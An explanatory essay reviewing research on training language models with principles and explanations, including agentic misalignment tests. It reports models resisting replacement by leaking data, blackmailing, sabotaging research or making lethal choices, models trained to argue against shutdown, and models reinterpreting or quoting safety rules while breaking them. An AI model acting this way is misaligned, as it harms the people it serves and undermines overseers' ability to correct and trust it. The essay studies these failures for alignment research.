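Principles may matter more when a model is trained on them before it is trained on examples. Several AI companies publish a *model specification* or *constitution*, a document that states how a model should behave and, in some cases, why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had a language model write many documents that discuss such a specification. They trained a base model to predict these documents, then fine-tuned it on examples of good behaviour. They call the first stage *midtraining* because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

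The first test used preferences about cheese. The examples showed an assistant preferring some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or no general taste. One model was first given documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another was given documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both were then given the same cheese examples. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

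The cheese examples are consistent with more than one lesson, just as the six labelled events fitted the welfare, injury and pain rules. Here the documents supplied the inductive bias that determined which lesson the models learned. The documents were not enough by themselves, because models trained on them but not on the cheese examples showed the values less strongly.

Li and colleagues then ran a more serious test, called *agentic misalignment*, in which a model works as a company's email assistant and learns from the emails that the company may replace it. The model could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The specification for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that its ends justify its means. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary conversations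 without emails or tools.

The table shows how often two Qwen models took harmful actions. In the middle column, the examples included reasoning about the specification, but the models had not been given the documents.

| Model | Starting rate | Examples with written reasoning | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents help less as the number of examples grows. Li and colleagues varied that number from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, models needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same result, depending on the model and the kind of example. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero with or without the documents. The principles were therefore not essential in this experiment, although the test may have become too easy to reveal any remaining difference.

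De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), who were not part of the project, retested some of these models in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They used two of the test's scenarios, one in which the model could cause a death and one in which it could leak data. Qwen3-32B misbehaved 12.3% of the time after training on examples alone and 4.3% after training on documents and examples, which is close to the original result. The whole improvement came from leaks, which fell from 20% to zero, while lethal choices rose from 4.7% to 8.7%.

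When the researchers tried to repeat the training by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 of the examples, without any documents, the model misbehaved only 2% to 3% of the time. They measured this in a separate session, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but some of the documents' apparent advantage on this model may be due to chance in one training run.

They also found that training on the examples, which another company's model had written, made Qwen3-32B less capable. Its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from about 70% to 46%, partly because it often failed to finish an answer. A model might do less harm simply because it can't finish its work. But when they mixed in some of Qwen3-32B's own answers to unrelated questions, its score recovered to 69% and it still misbehaved only 4% of the time.

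### Bare rules, extra rules and explanations

Li and colleagues wrote three specifications that shared the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third instead added many sub-rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misalignment compared with the rules alone.

Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify a harmful action. With bare rules, this happened in 20% of cases for one Qwen model and 6% for the other. Sub-rules reduced the rates to 12% and 2%, and explanations to 2% and zero. Kripke's sceptic raises this kind of reinterpretation as a theoretical possibility. An explanation may make it harder because a reading that permits harm has to fit the rule's purpose as well as its wording.

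The experiment covers five rules and one kind of test. In Bluesky's case, detailed rules helped more consistently than principles, perhaps because the models had a different task. A moderator has to judge cases as the platform would, and a rule's purpose rarely determines exactly which cases it covers. A model that is looking for an excuse to break a rule can already identify roughly what the rule forbids.

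### Good conduct with and without reasons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has compared examples of good conduct with examples that also explain the conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) began with Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful option in 22% of trials across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

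The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and kept only the responses in which Claude resisted temptation. Training on about 10,000 of these responses reduced the rate only to 15%. They then added instructions to the prompt that encouraged Claude to be honest, open and respectful of rules, collected its new responses, and removed the instructions before training. Claude also resisted temptation in these responses, but it discussed the ethics of the situation more often. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

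| Training data | Approximate size | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the conversations in the last row, a person rather than the AI faces the dilemma and asks for advice, so the material looks much less like the test. Training on it still worked as well as training on about 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Earlier, training on scenarios like those in the test had improved the test score without improving behaviour on other measures.

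Claude produced the advice by writing a first answer and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19%. They conclude that examples of good behaviour are often not enough, and that a model has to learn why the behaviour makes sense.

The results support that conclusion, but the comparisons vary more than whether reasons are given. Rewriting an answer to fit a constitution can improve the advice as well as the reasons for it. In the scenarios, some conduct-only responses ignored the opportunity to do wrong. A response that mentions and rejects the opportunity shows a learner which feature of a long and complicated case mattered. A label that identified that feature, with no ethical argument, might provide some of the same benefit.

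Anthropic designed the models, the training and most of the tests, and it has an interest in showing that its methods work. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other companies might get different results, that they mostly studied small and medium-sized models, and that good scores on their tests don't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They also don't claim that explanations would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

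### How much the content of a reason matters

De la Fuente and Conmy tested the idea on a behaviour with no moral significance. They trained a small model on mathematics problems whose worked solutions ended with the final answer in a box. The model boxed its answers to other questions, such as what gift to buy, only 10% of the time. When every training solution opened with a sentence saying that the writer always boxes the final answer, that rate rose to 95%.

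The sentence states a policy but gives no reason for boxing answers. The word "always" specifies how far the policy extends, which the mathematics examples leave open. Much of the effect didn't depend on what the sentence said. The rate was 62.5% with a sentence that only described the problem as one of a larger set, and between about 21% and 45% with other irrelevant sentences. So the content of the policy accounts for between 32 and 73 percentage points, depending on which irrelevant sentence is used for comparison.

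The researchers have no explanation for the effect of the irrelevant sentences. The model may have learned to begin every answer with the sentence, and the familiar opening may then have led to the familiar ending. Whatever the explanation, an experiment that adds reasons to examples needs a comparison that adds something else instead. "Teaching Claude Why" does not include a group of responses padded with equally long, ethically irrelevant text.

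In a second experiment, closer to the subject of harm, de la Fuente and Conmy trained models on practical advice that involved animals, such as how to deal with pests. One version of the advice appealed to the animals' suffering. Another made the same recommendations but gave mostly ordinary reasons, such as convenience. On new questions, models trained on the first version expressed more concern for animals. However, the judge scored expressed concern, so a model could have raised its score just by copying the style of the training answers.

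They also trained models to argue against being shut down. Again, the version with the most explicit reasons had the strongest effect on behaviour in new cases. Reasons can therefore help models generalise bad lessons as well as good ones, so a developer who explains her labels badly might do more damage than one who doesn't explain them.

### When examples contradict the principles

In the cheese experiment, every example agreed with the documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues, none of whom works for a large AI developer, examined what happens when a few examples contradict the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to jobs. The AI could choose the cheapest crew, or follow a charter that ignores price and favours qualified crews that have had less work.

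The main experiments used a model with 110 billion parameters. Some copies were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who minimise cost. All were then trained on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. On new jobs where the motives conflicted, the copies trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and those trained on the cost documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This confirms, with a much larger model, that documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples.

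The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions (2%) with ones that favoured cost over the charter. After this change, the copy that had been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it only 13% of the time.

Baines and colleagues treat this as a sign that the lessons of the documents are brittle, but a sensible learner might do the same. After the replacement, "choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 decisions and the charter fits only 98% of them, so a learner that trusted its labels would drop the charter. However, developers can't assume their labels are that accurate. Majumdar's team judged 16% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful to be safe. Ordinary mistakes might do less damage than the 164 decisions, which all supported the same rival motive, but biased annotators could produce a similar pattern.

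In another experiment, documents helped models follow rules that no example covered. The team fine-tuned models on decisions that involved only five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents made no difference for those five, because models that had never read about the charter learned them perfectly from the decisions. For the other two, reading the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

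Even that improvement came partly from cases. Many of the documents contained worked examples of dispatchers applying the clauses. When the researchers replaced the examples for the two missing clauses with general descriptions of the same length, the improvement shrank. In a separate test with an invented programming language, models became less likely to follow the rules that had not been demonstrated as fine-tuning continued.

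Later training can also wear away what a model has learned, even if the new training data doesn't contradict the principles. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training the two versions of Qwen3-32B from the midtraining project on harmless, unrelated questions. At the worst point, the version trained on examples alone had lost 88% of its improvement in behaviour, and the version also trained on the documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. If more runs give similar results, teaching principles through documents reduces the loss of good behaviour but doesn't prevent it.

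### Knowing that something is harmful and acting on it

A model can retain a principle and stop following it. The charter-trained model that had seen 164 contrary decisions could still recite the charter in conversation and endorsed it about as often as the model that still followed it. Another model, which the team trained by reinforcement learning, sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. A developer who only asked such models about their principles would not notice that they weren't following them.

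Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, found a simpler version of the same gap. He fine-tuned a small model on code with security flaws, using one version of the data that left the code unmarked and another that added warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Before fine-tuning, the model produced flawed code in 16.7% of tests. This rose to 83.3% after training on the unmarked code and 76.7% after training on the code with warnings.

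All the reported rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests only about 30 outputs for each condition. With so few, even a fairly large benefit from the warnings could have gone undetected. Still, 76.7% is far above the starting rate, and the warnings didn't teach the model to avoid the code.

Enkhbayar concludes that the model trained on warnings learned what tends to follow a warning, not what the warning means. But the result doesn't show that the model couldn't tell good code from bad. Fine-tuning rewarded it for predicting the whole text, first the warning and then the flawed code, and it reproduced both, with the warning in every output. If the training had shown it the code and rewarded it for producing the warning, the same material would have taught it to detect flaws. Whether a labelled example teaches a model to recognise harm or to cause it depends on which part of the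 example the model learns to produce.

He also reports that the model's activations were alike for flawed code with and without a warning, and takes this as evidence that the model doesn't separate describing a flaw from committing it. But the flawed code was present both times, so similar activations are roughly what one would expect. And telling the model that its training might be compromised reduced the flawed outputs to zero, which would be hard to explain if it couldn't tell the two kinds of code apart.

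Training can also change how a model uses a rule against harm without removing the rule. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a model a short constitution that included such a rule, then gave it further training that rewarded breaking it. The model learned to break the rule, but in most cases where it did so, it still mentioned the rule in its written reasoning and argued that it didn't apply. The original model, given the same further training but no constitution, argued this way much less often.

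The further training may have narrowed the model's concept of harm, or it may have left the concept unchanged and taught the model to make excuses. Researchers could test this by asking the model to judge the same cases as a neutral party. If it called them harmful, the training had changed only its conduct.

Versions of the constitution gave different reasons for the rules, or none, and this made little difference. That seems to conflict with the finding that explanations stop models from reinterpreting their rules. However, the midtraining study measured models that nobody had since rewarded for breaking the rules. The reasons were also of a different kind. In one version, the reason to follow the rules was that the constitution assigned them, and another version derived them from the interests of the United States. Neither reason explains what harm does to its victims, so neither would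 help a model decide whether an unfamiliar case was harmful. Khursheed and colleagues studied one model and taught it each version only once.

The misalignment tests are therefore indirect evidence on whether labels can teach the concept of harm. They measure what a model does when harm would serve its goals. In one of Anthropic's sample transcripts, the model writes that using someone's secret as leverage could count as blackmail, but recommends it anyway. Training with reasons changed how such models behaved, but they may already have had the concept before that training.

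### Whether reasons depend on concepts from pretraining

A model can use an explanation only if it understands the words. "This is harmful because she didn't consent" doesn't help a learner that has no concept of consent. The pretraining data for the models in these experiments included such words, and there is some evidence that the effect of the explanations depended on this.

For Anthropic's training material, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice and Claude rewrote it to fit the constitution. Training on the rewritten advice then improved Claude Sonnet 4. So the model could already produce the reasons when given the relevant principles, and training seems to have made it use them unprompted. De la Fuente and Conmy found something similar with Qwen3-32B. After it was trained on answers it had written to follow the midtraining project's specification, its rate of harmful choices fell from 40–46%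 to 12%.

Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including AIs in science fiction. They found that Claude behaved worse in one scenario when the prompt gave it another name. Training on invented stories about admirable AIs improved its behaviour, even though the stories didn't cover the test situations. With a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Stories can improve behaviour without defining anything, provided that the model has already learned what makes a character admirable.

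One could try to test the dependence by removing material from pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models whose pretraining text contained no discussion of AI. When the researchers later added documents about AI systems behaving well, these models were slightly less misaligned than models pretrained on the usual discussion of AI. So a model can benefit from such documents without earlier training on text about AI. But the pretraining text still included what people write about hurting and helping one another.

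The invented charter provides a contrasting test, since no model could have read about it during pretraining. Its undemonstrated clauses had only a weak effect on models' choices, as one would expect if reasons work best when they draw on familiar ideas. Model size also mattered, since a model with 4 billion parameters didn't change its choices however much it read about the charter. Another possible explanation for the weak result is that the charter is largely a list of tie-breaking procedures, and someone who understood five of its clauses could not work out the other two. Rules about harm are more closely related, since a person who sees why poisoning is wrong has some idea why selling contaminated food is wrong.

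Even the charter relied on ordinary concepts such as skill, rest and taking turns. This suggests that an explanation could teach a model a new concept by combining ones it already has. For example, a model that had the concepts of a right and an interest might learn Feinberg's concept of harm from his definition. The models in these experiments got their existing concepts from pretraining, and no researcher tried to explain harm to a model that had never read about people being hurt.
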